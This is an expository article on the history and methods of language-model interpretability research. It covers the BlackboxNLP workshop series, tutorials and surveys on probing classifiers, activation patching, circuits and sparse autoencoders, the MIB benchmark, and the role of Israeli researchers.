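# Shared venues and standards in language model interpretability: BlackboxNLP, tutorials and the MIB benchmark

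## Two research communities that study the inside of language models

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained AI model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. It is needed for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody writes their inner workings by hand. Developers design a training procedure that processes vast amounts of text and sets the millions or billions of numbers the model's behaviour depends on. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

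Two groups of researchers study the inside of language models. One belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The other formed around the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and has close ties to AI safety. Since 2018, researchers have set up a workshop series, tutorials, surveys, a benchmark and a competition that could help the two groups share methods and tests. Researchers at Israeli universities, especially the Technion in Haifa, took part in several of these efforts.

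### How a transformer predicts the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A competent reader would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and a transformer arrives at the same word through a fixed series of steps.

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The model then revises the vector at each position layer by layer, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads and feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the tokens before it and copies information from those with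 high weight. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time and transform the information already there.

Both kinds of component add their output to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to a shared memory, where one layer can write information that a much later layer reads. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that each head works with only a small portion of the vector's dimensions. Several heads can therefore use the same stream without interfering with one another. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the same account in equations.

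In the example, the vector at the last word, "to", initially contains no information about Mary or John. If the model prefers "Mary", some attention heads must have brought information about the names to that position. Even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, completed 92% of such sentences correctly when *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested it.

A model's activations are the vectors that its parts compute for a particular input. With an open model, a researcher can record all of them and overwrite any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The difficulty is working out what the activations represent, because they are unlabeled numbers.

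### What it means to interpret one

Under the definition in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a person understands a network's decision-making to the extent that knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. The paper distinguishes two ways of working. A researcher can start from a human concept and search the network for a part that corresponds to it, or take the network apart, guess what each part does, and test the guess.

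Researchers use the second route because networks often solve problems in ways that nobody would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which express functions as sums of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers recognised the method only afterwards.

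Four basic moves recur in the work of both communities.

**Reading information out of activations.** To test whether a model's vector for a sentence contains the sentence's length, a researcher can train a small classifier on vectors from many sentences to predict length from the vector alone, then score it on sentences it has not seen. This classifier is called a probe, or probing classifier. Yossi Adi, Yonatan Belinkov, Yoav Goldberg and two colleagues published an early example of the method in 2017. A high score suggests that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Even the evidence that the information is present can be misleading. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many badly designed probes appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

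**Changing activations.** This method directly tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. For example, a researcher can pair the Mary-and-John sentence with a counterfactual version, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual sentence and saves the activation of one attention head, then runs the original sentence with the saved activation in place of the head's own. If the model's preference shifts from "Mary" towards "John", that head carries information that affects the choice. This is usually called activation patching. Its advocates prefer it to adding noise or setting the head to zero because the pasted value is one the head actually produces on some input.

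**Finding a circuit.** A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. For example, given the text "ABABA", language models tend to predict "B". Part of the explanation is a pair of attention heads that work together. One locates an earlier "A", and the other attends to the token that came after it. To check a proposed circuit, researchers patch everything outside it and see whether the model's predictions stay roughly the same. Researchers disagree about how much a circuit must cover. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the strictest definition of a mechanistic explanation requires the whole causal path from input to output, and that this pair of heads does not meet it because it does not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

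**Finding features.** The most obvious units to study are neurons, the single dimensions of a vector inside the network, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Attention heads have the same problem, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Researchers therefore try to express activations in new units called features, each of which should represent one thing. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained without labels to reconstruct each activation from a few features in a very large set. Ideally, the neuron in the example would be replaced by three features, one each for law, DNA and Hebrew.

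### The two communities and their need for common tests

Saphra and Wiegreffe date the NLP analysis community's first focused analyses of neural language models to around 2016, before transformers existed. The community held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the main NLP conference gave the subject its own track. The mechanistic community goes back to the Circuits thread, a series of online articles about image models that OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020. Its leading figures turned to language models in 2021, and many newcomers joined them out of concern about the risks of advanced AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort researchers between the two communities by background and professional network, because their methods overlap too much to distinguish them.

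Barez and colleagues, who include members of both groups, see once-scattered communities converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability" and describe the field's standards as still evolving. Several surveys criticize the lack of results that can be compared across groups. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *The quest for the right mediator*, found that most studies devise their own evaluations and share no theoretical foundation, which makes progress hard to measure. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) goes further, arguing that explanations become unreliable without accepted measures, because nobody can tell an accurate account of a model's computation from a story that people have imposed on it.

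Two circuits reported for the same task may not be comparable. Suppose two teams each report a circuit for the Mary-and-John task, but one builds its counterfactual sentences by swapping the two names and the other by putting in a random third name. The first team has studied how the model picks between two names in the sentence, while the second has studied how it picks a name in the sentence over one that isn't there, which is an easier problem and may involve different components. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues write that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. They also found that researchers use "faithfulness", the usual name for how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, for two different goals, sometimes within one study.

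A better test becomes common only when researchers hear of it and learn to run it, and reviewers start to expect it. Much of this happens at conferences and through teaching, so what teachers leave out also matters. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a student who relies on them may never come across the earlier work on probes or the criticism of it.

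### How NLP conferences work

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, not in journals. The largest professional society in NLP is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose annual meeting is also called ACL. The society's other large yearly conference is EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing). Papers that pass peer review appear in the conference proceedings, which anyone can read for free in an online archive called the ACL Anthology. Most of the mechanistic community has preferred its own workshops and general machine learning conferences such as ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning).

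A workshop is a smaller meeting on one subject, usually a day long and attached to a large conference, with its own organisers, reviewers and proceedings. BlackboxNLP's *The Ninth Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2026) gives a typical timetable. The organisers scheduled the workshop for 28 October 2026 at EMNLP in Budapest. Authors could submit a paper directly by 17 July, or by 28 August if it had already been reviewed by ACL Rolling Review, the association's central reviewing service. Decisions were due on 8 September. Authors could also have the same paper under review elsewhere, but had to withdraw it from the other venue if the workshop accepted it for its archival track. Two of the eight organisers, Belinkov and Dana Arad, work at the Technion, and the other six work in the United States, the Netherlands, Croatia and Germany.

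Tutorials are teaching sessions, usually half a day long, in which a few specialists introduce a subject to conference attendees from other areas. Their slides and reading lists often stay in use for years.

A shared task is a competition in which the organisers release data and fix the scoring, teams run their own methods, and everyone's results go into one ranking. The proceedings then include a findings paper by the organisers and papers in which the teams describe their systems. BlackboxNLP ran a shared task in 2025 on MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The ACL Anthology's listing for *Dana Arad* contains both a findings paper and a system description from it.

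### The researchers in Israel

Yonatan Belinkov is an associate professor of computer science at the Technion and a founder of BlackboxNLP. He earned his doctorate at MIT in 2018 and then did research at Harvard, according to the Israel Young Academy. According to his homepage, he returned to Harvard for the 2025–2026 academic year as a visitor at the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026) describes his current work on detecting when a model is about to make something up and on erasing particular knowledge from a model.

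Five people who have worked with him recur in the story of the benchmark, and all five are among its authors:

- Dana Arad, a doctoral candidate, studies how information flows through language models and vision-language models, and how they handle facts, as Arad's homepage explains.
- Yaniv Nikankin, also a doctoral student, works on scaling up mechanistic methods across language, vision and biology.
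- Tal Haklay, another doctoral student, develops interpretability methods for large-scale analysis and real-world settings, according to Haklay's homepage.
- Anja Reusch is a postdoctoral fellow who came from Dresden. The Azrieli Foundation's *Anja Reusch* gives her subject as the inner workings of neural search engines.
- Hadas Orgad took a doctorate under Belinkov, as Schmidt Sciences' *Hadas Orgad* notes, and has since left the Technion. The Kempner Institute's *Hadas Orgad* lists her as a research fellow working on hallucinations, bias and unsafe outputs.

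The group has contacts in both research communities. According to the news page of the Technion's NLP laboratory, Belinkov, Orgad and Haklay attended the New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in September 2024.

Mor Geva has ties to both communities, having trained in NLP and co-organised a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML in 2024. She is a senior lecturer at Tel Aviv University, a rank equivalent to assistant professor, and has been a visiting researcher at Google. The university's page *Dr. Mor Geva* describes her aim as understanding the inner workings of large language models to make them more transparent and easier to control. Its current staff page lists her as *Dr. Mor Pipek*, but she publishes as Geva.

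Yoav Goldberg is a professor at Bar-Ilan University whose students and co-authors did much of the early work on probes. According to his homepage, parts of which are years old, he is also research director of the Israeli branch of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The publications listed for his EU-funded project in CORDIS, the EU's research database, include a 2020 BlackboxNLP paper and LM-Debugger, a tool he built with Geva and others for inspecting and altering a model's computation. Yanai Elazar, a co-author of the BlackboxNLP paper, is now an assistant professor at Bar-Ilan.

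Yuval Pinter is a senior lecturer at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, where he heads an NLP laboratory, according to the university's *Yuval Pinter*. In 2019 he and Sarah Wiegreffe took part in an early dispute over whether a model's attention weights explain its outputs. He later edited the fourth BlackboxNLP proceedings with Belinkov and five others, a volume listed in IIT Gandhinagar's bibliography for *Yuval Pinter*.

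### Three signs of a shared standard

Whether the workshops, tutorials, surveys and benchmark produced standards that both communities use depends on what "standard" means. The word is loose enough to allow almost any answer, but there are three signs that can be checked.

The two communities lack a common vocabulary. Replacing an activation with its value on a counterfactual input goes by at least three names: activation patching, resampling ablation and interchange intervention. The term "activation patching" also covers zeroing an activation or adding noise to it. With a common vocabulary, papers and courses from both communities would define such terms in the same way.

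Another is common tests, meaning that researchers from both communities run their methods on the same data and models and score them by the same rules. Showing this requires directly comparable results from both communities, not just a published benchmark.

The last is whether people outside the group that made the standard use it. Citations are weak evidence of this, since a paper can cite a benchmark and then test its method some other way. Ties between makers and users also matter in a field this small. The ACL Anthology's listing for *Yonatan Belinkov* shows that Belinkov and Arad helped edit the 2025 BlackboxNLP proceedings. Both also co-wrote a competition entry in that volume, on a benchmark they had helped build.

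## What the workshop records show, 2018 to 2026

Tal Linzen, of Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, organised the first BlackboxNLP with Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała, of Tilburg University in the Netherlands. All three built computer models of how people learn and process language. In May, Linzen (2018) announced the workshop on a mailing list for linguists, in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*. He invited people from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience to meet at EMNLP in Brussels that autumn.

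The list of topics reflected the organisers' interests. One topic was using techniques from neuroscience, where researchers compare patterns of brain activity, to compare the vectors inside a network. Another was scaling up methods from the 1990s, when networks were far smaller. The organisers also wanted studies that use carefully chosen sentences to test which grammatical rules a network has learned, but they did not list AI safety as a topic.

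Authors had eight weeks to submit, and more did than the organisers had expected. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) give the number of submissions as 75 in their report on the event, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, but the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2018) give it as 76. More than 600 EMNLP attendees signed up for the workshop. This measures interest only within NLP, since the Circuits thread did not begin until more than a year later. The programme contained 33 full papers, 23 short abstracts and three invited talks, the first by Goldberg.

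### The four themes of the first workshop

Most of the networks studied in 2018 were recurrent, meaning they read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Transformers were a year old, and Alishahi and colleagues describe only two studies of what happens inside one. They group most of the work under four themes.

The first was changing the input and watching how the output changes. One team removed the punctuation from sentences and found that neural parsers, programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure, handled this worse than the older parsers they had replaced. Another team tested the word "any", which is fine in "I did not eat any cookies" but odd in "I ate any cookies". Their network identified where "any" was allowed, but less reliably when the word that permits it was further away.

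Many other authors trained a classifier to read information out of a network's internal states. The technique had at least four names at the time: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding. The NLP community therefore lacked a common vocabulary for its favourite method well before a second interpretability community existed.

The best paper award went to Mario Giulianelli and four colleagues, who used such classifiers to find where a network stores whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. When the classifier got this wrong, they adjusted the network's internal state in the direction that would correct the classifier's output, and the network became better at predicting text. This is an early example of testing an interpretation by changing activations as well as reading them.

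Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman showed why it is risky to rely only on reading information out of a network. They trained classifiers to recover parts of speech from an untrained network with random settings, and accuracy was still quite high. They attributed this to the random states preserving the identity of nearby words, from which the classifier can learn the parts of speech. A good score may therefore reflect what the classifier has learned rather than what the network has learned.

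The third theme was building networks that are easier to interpret. One team attached a stack to a network. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested structures such as clauses within clauses. Researchers can see what the network adds to the stack and removes from it. But the network made little use of the stack when the rest of it was an LSTM, a powerful type of recurrent network. Alishahi and colleagues concluded that adding a readable part is not enough if the network can do the task without it.

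Finally, several groups studied artificial languages with exact rules. Two of them trained recurrent networks to recognise strings of correctly matched brackets. The networks handled short strings but did badly on strings longer than those in their training data. Goldberg's talk, which the BlackboxNLP (2018) website lists as *Trying to Understand Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Processing*, covered a related difference between two popular recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU. To recognise a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, a network has to count. An LSTM can add one to a memory cell for each "a" and subtract one for each "b". A GRU's memory always stays between −1 and 1, so on a computer with limited precision it soon runs out of distinguishable values. The two designs perform about equally well in ordinary applications, so their scores there would not have revealed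 this difference.

### The call for evaluation standards

Alishahi and colleagues ended their report by noting that they had seen "no consensus on the best way of evaluating the different analytical techniques". Some authors had only checked whether a method's results looked plausible and matched what they already believed. Others had asked people to judge a model's explanations, but an explanation can match a human reason without showing what caused the output. For example, if a program labels a film review as negative and an explanation method highlights the word "dull", most people would approve, but the program may have reacted to something else in the review.

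They called agreement on evaluation a major challenge for the immediate future, asked for benchmarks and shared tasks, and considered gradual standardisation crucial. These requests concern two kinds of test. The datasets that were already popular in 2018 test a model, for instance by checking whether it prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They don't show whether a probe or a highlighted word gives a correct account of how the model made its choice. That requires a test of the analysis method itself, and hardly any such tests existed in 2018.

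The organisers first tried a common exercise at the third workshop, BlackboxNLP 2020, and called it a shared interpretation mission. Only one paper from it appears in the proceedings, in which Jaap Jumelet presents diagNNose, a software library for analysing activations. Shared software can make it easier to run the same methods, but methods were not scored against each other. The workshop had no competition with a ranking until the shared task of 2025, seven years after the first workshop.

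Individual authors made more progress on the problem. In a paper in the same 2020 volume, Hao built small LSTMs by hand, so the correct explanation of their behaviour was known in advance, and then applied five methods that highlight the parts of an input responsible for an output. All five failed to give the expected explanations, even though the networks were simple and solved their tasks perfectly.

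Three years later, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and three colleagues tested a set of explanations from OpenAI that had attracted wide attention. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of what individual neurons in GPT-2 XL respond to. Huang and colleagues checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fit its description and on no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence under GPT-4's scoring had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no expected effect. NLP researchers were now testing work from the mechanistic community, which is close to what the 2018 report had asked for, but they used their own test rather than one the field had agreed on.

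Later calls for papers kept soliciting work on validity, so after eight years the organisers evidently don't regard the question as settled. The organisers of BlackboxNLP (2023) asked prospective authors how anyone knows that an analysis is valid. The topics for BlackboxNLP (2026) include "meta-evaluation", meaning the evaluation of analysis methods, and the call adds a special track for repeating earlier results. Four of the seven topics from 2018 also reappear in nearly the same words: methods from neuroscience, artificial languages, more interpretable designs and decoding information from internal states.

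### Size and organisers

The workshop has met every year since 2018, nearly always at EMNLP. The paper counts in the table exclude abstracts. Each is one lower than the total on the ACL Anthology's *BlackboxNLP* page, which appears to count the volume's front matter as an item. The 2026 organisers come from the call for papers, so there is no paper count for that year yet.

| Year | Host | Papers | Organisers | At Israeli universities that year |
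|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EMNLP | 33 | Linzen, Chrupała, Alishahi | None |
| 2019 | ACL | 28 | Linzen, Chrupała, Belinkov, Hupkes | None |
| 2020 | EMNLP | 32 | Alishahi, Belinkov, Chrupała, Hupkes, Pinter, Sajjad | Belinkov |
| 2021 | EMNLP | 43 | Bastings, Belinkov, Dupoux, Giulianelli, Hupkes, Pinter, Sajjad | Belinkov, Pinter |
| 2022 | EMNLP | 37 | Bastings, Belinkov, Elazar, Hupkes, Saphra, Wiegreffe | Belinkov |
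| 2023 | EMNLP | 29 | Belinkov, Hao, Jumelet, Kim, McCarthy, Mohebbi | Belinkov |
| 2024 | EMNLP | 35 | Belinkov, Kim, Jumelet, Mohebbi, Mueller, Chen | Belinkov |
| 2025 | EMNLP | 32 | Belinkov, Mueller, Kim, Mohebbi, Chen, Arad, Sarti | Belinkov, Arad |
| 2026 | EMNLP | – | Sarti, Mohebbi, Tutek, Arad, Feldhus, Chen, Mueller, Belinkov | Belinkov, Arad |

BlackboxNLP started large and stayed about the same size. The number of papers peaked in 2021 and was back to 32 by 2025. The workshop received 76 submissions in 2022, about as many as in 2018, and 66 in 2023. The proceedings don't include everything presented at the workshop, which also gives poster space to interpretability papers from Findings, a separate publication for papers that the main conference accepts without a place in its own programme. There were 28 of these posters in 2022 and 19 in 2023. Even so, any growth in interpretability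 research during these years happened mostly outside the workshop.

Workshop records show that Belinkov became an organiser of BlackboxNLP in its second year, although he is sometimes described as a founder, including in a later paper. In 2018 he was at MIT and served on the programme committee, which reviews submissions. He first appears as an organiser in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2019), with affiliations at Harvard and MIT, and the BlackboxNLP (2019) call for papers names him as the contact. His biography on the BlackboxNLP (2022) website lists 2019, 2020 and 2021 as the earlier editions he had helped to organise. He has been on every list of organisers since, which makes him the longest-serving organiser.

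Nobody at an Israeli university helped to organise the first two editions, but every edition since has had one or two such organisers in a group of six to eight. Dates matter here because some organisers changed institutions. Pinter was still a doctoral student at Georgia Tech when he helped to organise the 2020 edition, according to the BlackboxNLP (2020) website, and had moved to Ben-Gurion University by the time of BlackboxNLP (2021). Elazar had left Bar-Ilan for the Allen Institute for AI before he became an organiser in 2022.

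Israeli researchers also contributed papers, again in modest numbers. Goldberg co-wrote two of the 33 papers in 2018, two of the 32 in 2020 and one of the 37 in 2022. In 2023 the Israeli contributions were mainly posters. For example, Shahar Katz and Belinkov presented a tool for visualising how information flows through a transformer, and Geva co-wrote an abstract on adapters, small add-on modules for adjusting a trained model.

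### Methods that reached mechanistic research

Several methods that the mechanistic community now uses appeared in these proceedings, some before that community took an interest. In the clearest case, from 2020, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts studied how a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. "A dog is running" implies "An animal is running", but negation reverses the direction, so "No animal is running" implies "No dog is running". A simple algorithm for such cases would work out how the two nouns are related and then flip the answer if there is a negation.

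To test whether a model had learned this algorithm, they took the internal vector that should hold the relation between the nouns in one example and substituted it for the corresponding vector in another. If the model follows the algorithm, its answer should change exactly as the algorithm's would after the same swap. It did so on some groups of examples but not all, so they concluded that the model had learned the algorithm only in part. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and MIB's causal variable track relies on it. Geiger later became one of the benchmark's lead authors.

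In a BlackboxNLP 2022 paper, Nicola De Cao and three colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that controls a given behaviour. A network has too many possible sets to test one by one, so they gave every neuron an adjustable switch and trained all the switches together, with a penalty for each one that was on. In LSTM language models, they found that a handful of neurons controlled whether a verb was singular or plural, and another handful controlled a gender bias. One of the four, Dieuwke Hupkes, was also an organiser of the workshop that year.

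In the following year's volume, Abhijith Chintam and four colleagues compared methods from both communities by using them to look for the components of GPT-2 Small that produce gender bias. They used causal mediation analysis, an intervention method established in NLP; automated circuit discovery, which came from mechanistic researchers; and a new method that used learned masks, as De Cao's had. The three methods gave largely the same results about which components mattered, but needed very different amounts of computation. The comparison covered only one small model and one behaviour, so it couldn't establish which method was best in general, but it was the kind of work the organisers of the first workshop had hoped to see.

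By 2023, mechanistic researchers were also publishing at BlackboxNLP. That year's proceedings include a paper by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg. They studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier research had found that the network keeps track of the board, but had needed a complicated probe to read it. Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler linear probe works if it classifies pieces as "my piece" and "your piece" instead of black and white. They could then change the network's representation of the board, and with it the predicted moves, by adding a vector to its activations. The NLP community had been refining probes, the paper's main tool, since before the first BlackboxNLP workshop.

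In 2024 Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy published a test of attribution patching for finding circuits. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each connection a researcher wants to check. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the connections from two forward runs and one backward run, the kind of calculation used to train models. On average it recovered known circuits better than slower automated methods did. Other researchers had worked out those circuits by hand, so the result depends on the accuracy of their work.

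The link to sparse autoencoders is looser. In the 2021 proceedings, Adly Templeton rewrote word vectors as combinations of a few elements from a large set, each with a meaning a person could recognise. Templeton was later the first author of Anthropic's best-known paper on sparse autoencoders, which break down activations on the same principle. By 2021 researchers had been using sparse representations for years to make vectors readable, and a paper at the first BlackboxNLP had done so with sentence vectors.

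This doesn't prove that the workshop passed the methods on. Geiger and his co-authors developed interchange interventions further in papers at other conferences, and later users may have learned the technique from those. Most researchers read new papers online long before they are presented, so a paper's venue often shows only which reviewers accepted it. The proceedings do show that by November 2020, the same year the Circuits thread began, NLP researchers had published the idea of testing a hypothesised algorithm by swapping activations.

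### Mechanistic research on the programme and at its own meetings

The 2022 programme is the first sign that the organisers were trying to attract mechanistic interpretability researchers. Catherine Olsson of Anthropic, one of the three invited speakers, spoke about induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated patterns such as "ABABA". She reported in her abstract that these heads form at the same point in training as models suddenly get better at using earlier parts of a text. Her team had strong causal evidence that the heads were responsible for this improvement in small models without feed-forward blocks, but only correlations in larger models. Another invited speaker, David Bau of Northeastern University in Boston, described how to change a single fact in a language model by editing the numbers that store it.

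The list of topics that year still didn't mention mechanistic interpretability. The organisers added it in 2023, together with "reverse engineering of neural computations", and Antoine Bosselut of the Swiss university EPFL gave an invited talk with "Mechanistic Interpretability" in its title. None of the 29 paper titles in the 2023 proceedings contains the word "mechanistic" or "circuit", although both ideas appear in some of the papers.

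Meanwhile, the mechanistic community was setting up its own meetings. The organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop included Geva, Nanda, and Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford. Northeastern University, Bau's employer, hosted the New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which members of Belinkov's group attended. Unlike BlackboxNLP, these meetings offered mechanistic researchers an audience that did not have to come from NLP.

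Israeli researchers had a much larger part in the Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML in 2025, which was about how to put findings about the inside of models to practical use. Four of its seven organisers came from the groups in Israel: Haklay, Orgad and Reusch from the Technion and Geva from Tel Aviv University. The other three had also taken part in BlackboxNLP. Sarah Wiegreffe had helped organise it in 2022, and Marius Mosbach and Ian Tenney had both published in its 2020 proceedings. At least in this case, the new workshop was more a second meeting place for some of the same people than a rival to BlackboxNLP.

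## What the tutorials and surveys taught

Tutorials and surveys show what researchers thought a newcomer had to know, since a three-hour tutorial has to leave out most of the subject. If the two communities were coming to share terms and tests, these should appear in their teaching.

### The 2019 survey

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) reviewed the field as it stood just after the first BlackboxNLP. Both authors worked at MIT, and Belinkov was also at Harvard. An ACL journal published the survey in 2019, and three later tutorials included it in their reading lists.

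Belinkov and Glass explained the need for analysis by comparing neural networks with the systems they replaced. In those older systems, engineers chose the features, such as a word's part of speech, and could in theory check how much weight the system gave to each. A neural network starts from raw text, so much of the early research was on whether networks had learned the same features without being given them.

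The usual way to find out was to train a classifier on the network's activations, and this was the survey's first category. The second was visualisation, mainly of activations and attention weights. The third was challenge sets, which are collections of test sentences that each target a particular difficulty, such as a verb far from its subject. The fourth was adversarial examples, which are inputs that researchers change just enough to change the model's answer. These are harder to make for text than for images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. Belinkov and Glass found little research in their fifth category, explaining individual predictions.

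Experiments in which researchers erased part of a network and measured the effect on its output were listed under "other methods", alongside studies of artificial languages. Circuit research now depends on such experiments.

The survey already contained the main objection to classifiers. In one study of machine translation, a classifier could read the right tense from the model's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the right tense. Information can evidently be present in the vectors without reaching the output. Belinkov and Glass therefore asked for measures of causation as well as correlation. They also noted that researchers often judged an analysis method by a few examples, if they evaluated it at all.

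### The ACL tutorial of 2020

Belinkov taught much of this material in a tutorial at ACL on 5 July 2020, with Sebastian Gehrmann of Google and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University. It was the first tutorial on the subject at an ACL conference. Belinkov was about to move from Harvard and MIT to the Technion.

Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020) wrote in the proposal for their tutorial, *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*, that research on the subject was "so far lacking a common framework and methodology". They expected participants to know the core concepts of linguistics and the basics of machine learning. Their slides gave three reasons to study the inside of a model: to build better systems with less trial and error, to hold systems accountable, and to learn about human language. They did not list the risks of advanced AI, which drew many people to the mechanistic interpretability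 community.

Belinkov and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire for planning an analysis or judging someone else's. The analyst first states the goal, such as debugging a model or teaching students how it works. The analyst then states how to quantify the outcome, who the user is, and how much the user knows. The instructors filled it in for each family of methods.

| Method | How to measure the outcome | What the user has to know |
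|---|---|---|
| Probing classifiers | Comparisons of performance | The model and the problem domain |
| Challenge sets | Relative accuracy on different sets | The linguistic phenomenon, but nothing about the model |
| Interactive visualisation of neurons | Hypotheses about the model's behaviour | Enough to understand the labels attached to the text |

The questionnaire can help a researcher choose a method, but it cannot show which of two methods describes a model more accurately. One method may produce a classifier's accuracy and another a promising hypothesis, and these cannot be compared on the same scale.

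### Probing classifiers and their controls

Belinkov's part of the tutorial was mostly about probing classifiers. To study a translation model, for example, a researcher freezes its weights, runs it on sentences in which every word is labeled with its part of speech, and records each word's vector at one layer. A classifier, called the probe, learns to predict the labels from these vectors, and its accuracy on new sentences is used to measure how much the layer encodes about parts of speech.

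Some of the most popular results came from comparing layers. In translation models, probes recovered a word's form, such as its tense or number, best from the lower layers. But models with more layers translate better, so the upper layers had to be doing something useful. Further probes recovered relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, better from the upper layers.

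Comparisons like this are easier to interpret than a single score. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2022, Belinkov (2021) gave the example of a probe that scores 87.8. Nobody can tell whether that is high or low without something to compare it with. Human performance or a model built specially for the labelling task can provide an upper limit. For a lower limit, researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights. If the random network gives 85, training has added very little that the probe can detect. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman had shown at the first BlackboxNLP that probes on random networks can score surprisingly high.

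John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe memorises, which a random network doesn't show. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always be 14. The model cannot have learned these labels from its own training, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 95% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 2 points, so its 97% would be poor evidence about the model.

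They found that linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, tend to be selective, while more complex probes often have high accuracy and low selectivity. The control suits properties of single words, but Belinkov noted that it is less clear how to apply it to those of whole sentences.

Not everyone agreed that probes should be simple. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues treated probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount that a vector *h* reveals about a label *z*:

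I(*h*; *z*) = H(*z*) − H(*z* | *h*)

H(*z*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and H(*z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A better probe estimates the remaining uncertainty more accurately, so they argued for using the most complex probe available. They also showed that, under mild assumptions, the vector contains exactly as much information about the label as the original sentence does. On this view, a perfect probe would reveal nothing about what the network had done with the sentence. Belinkov and colleagues raised this problem with their audience and answered that researchers can still ask how easy the information is to extract.

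Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured this by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. In one of their tests, a probe reached 96.3% accuracy on a control task with random labels, but the high bit count showed that it had memorised them.

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it didn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors. Yanai Elazar, Yoav Goldberg and two colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses a property. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on from the vectors, and repeated this until a probe could find little trace of the property. They then checked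 how well the model still predicted words. Removing a property that was easy to read from the vectors did not necessarily change the predictions much. Mario Giulianelli's team had come to a more favourable conclusion in 2018, when they used a probe to correct a network's internal state and its grammar improved.

Belinkov concluded that probes can hardly support absolute claims about the quality of a model's vectors. With good controls, they can support relative claims, such as that one layer makes a property easier to extract than another, and interventions may show which properties the model uses. Researchers also have to decide in advance what to look for, so a probe is most useful to people who already have a good idea of what a model might contain. Belinkov recommended different controls for different goals, which is sensible, but two studies that follow this advice may still produce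 scores that aren't comparable.

### Behaviour, pictures and the first causal methods

Pavlick taught what researchers can learn from a model's behaviour alone. A common test uses minimal pairs, such as "The boy by the boats is smiling" and the same sentence with "are". Such tests work on any kind of model and need no theory of how the model stores grammar. But they reveal little about how a model solves a task or why it fails, and a failure may be due to the training data. Pavlick also warned that developers can fit their models too closely to a popular challenge set.

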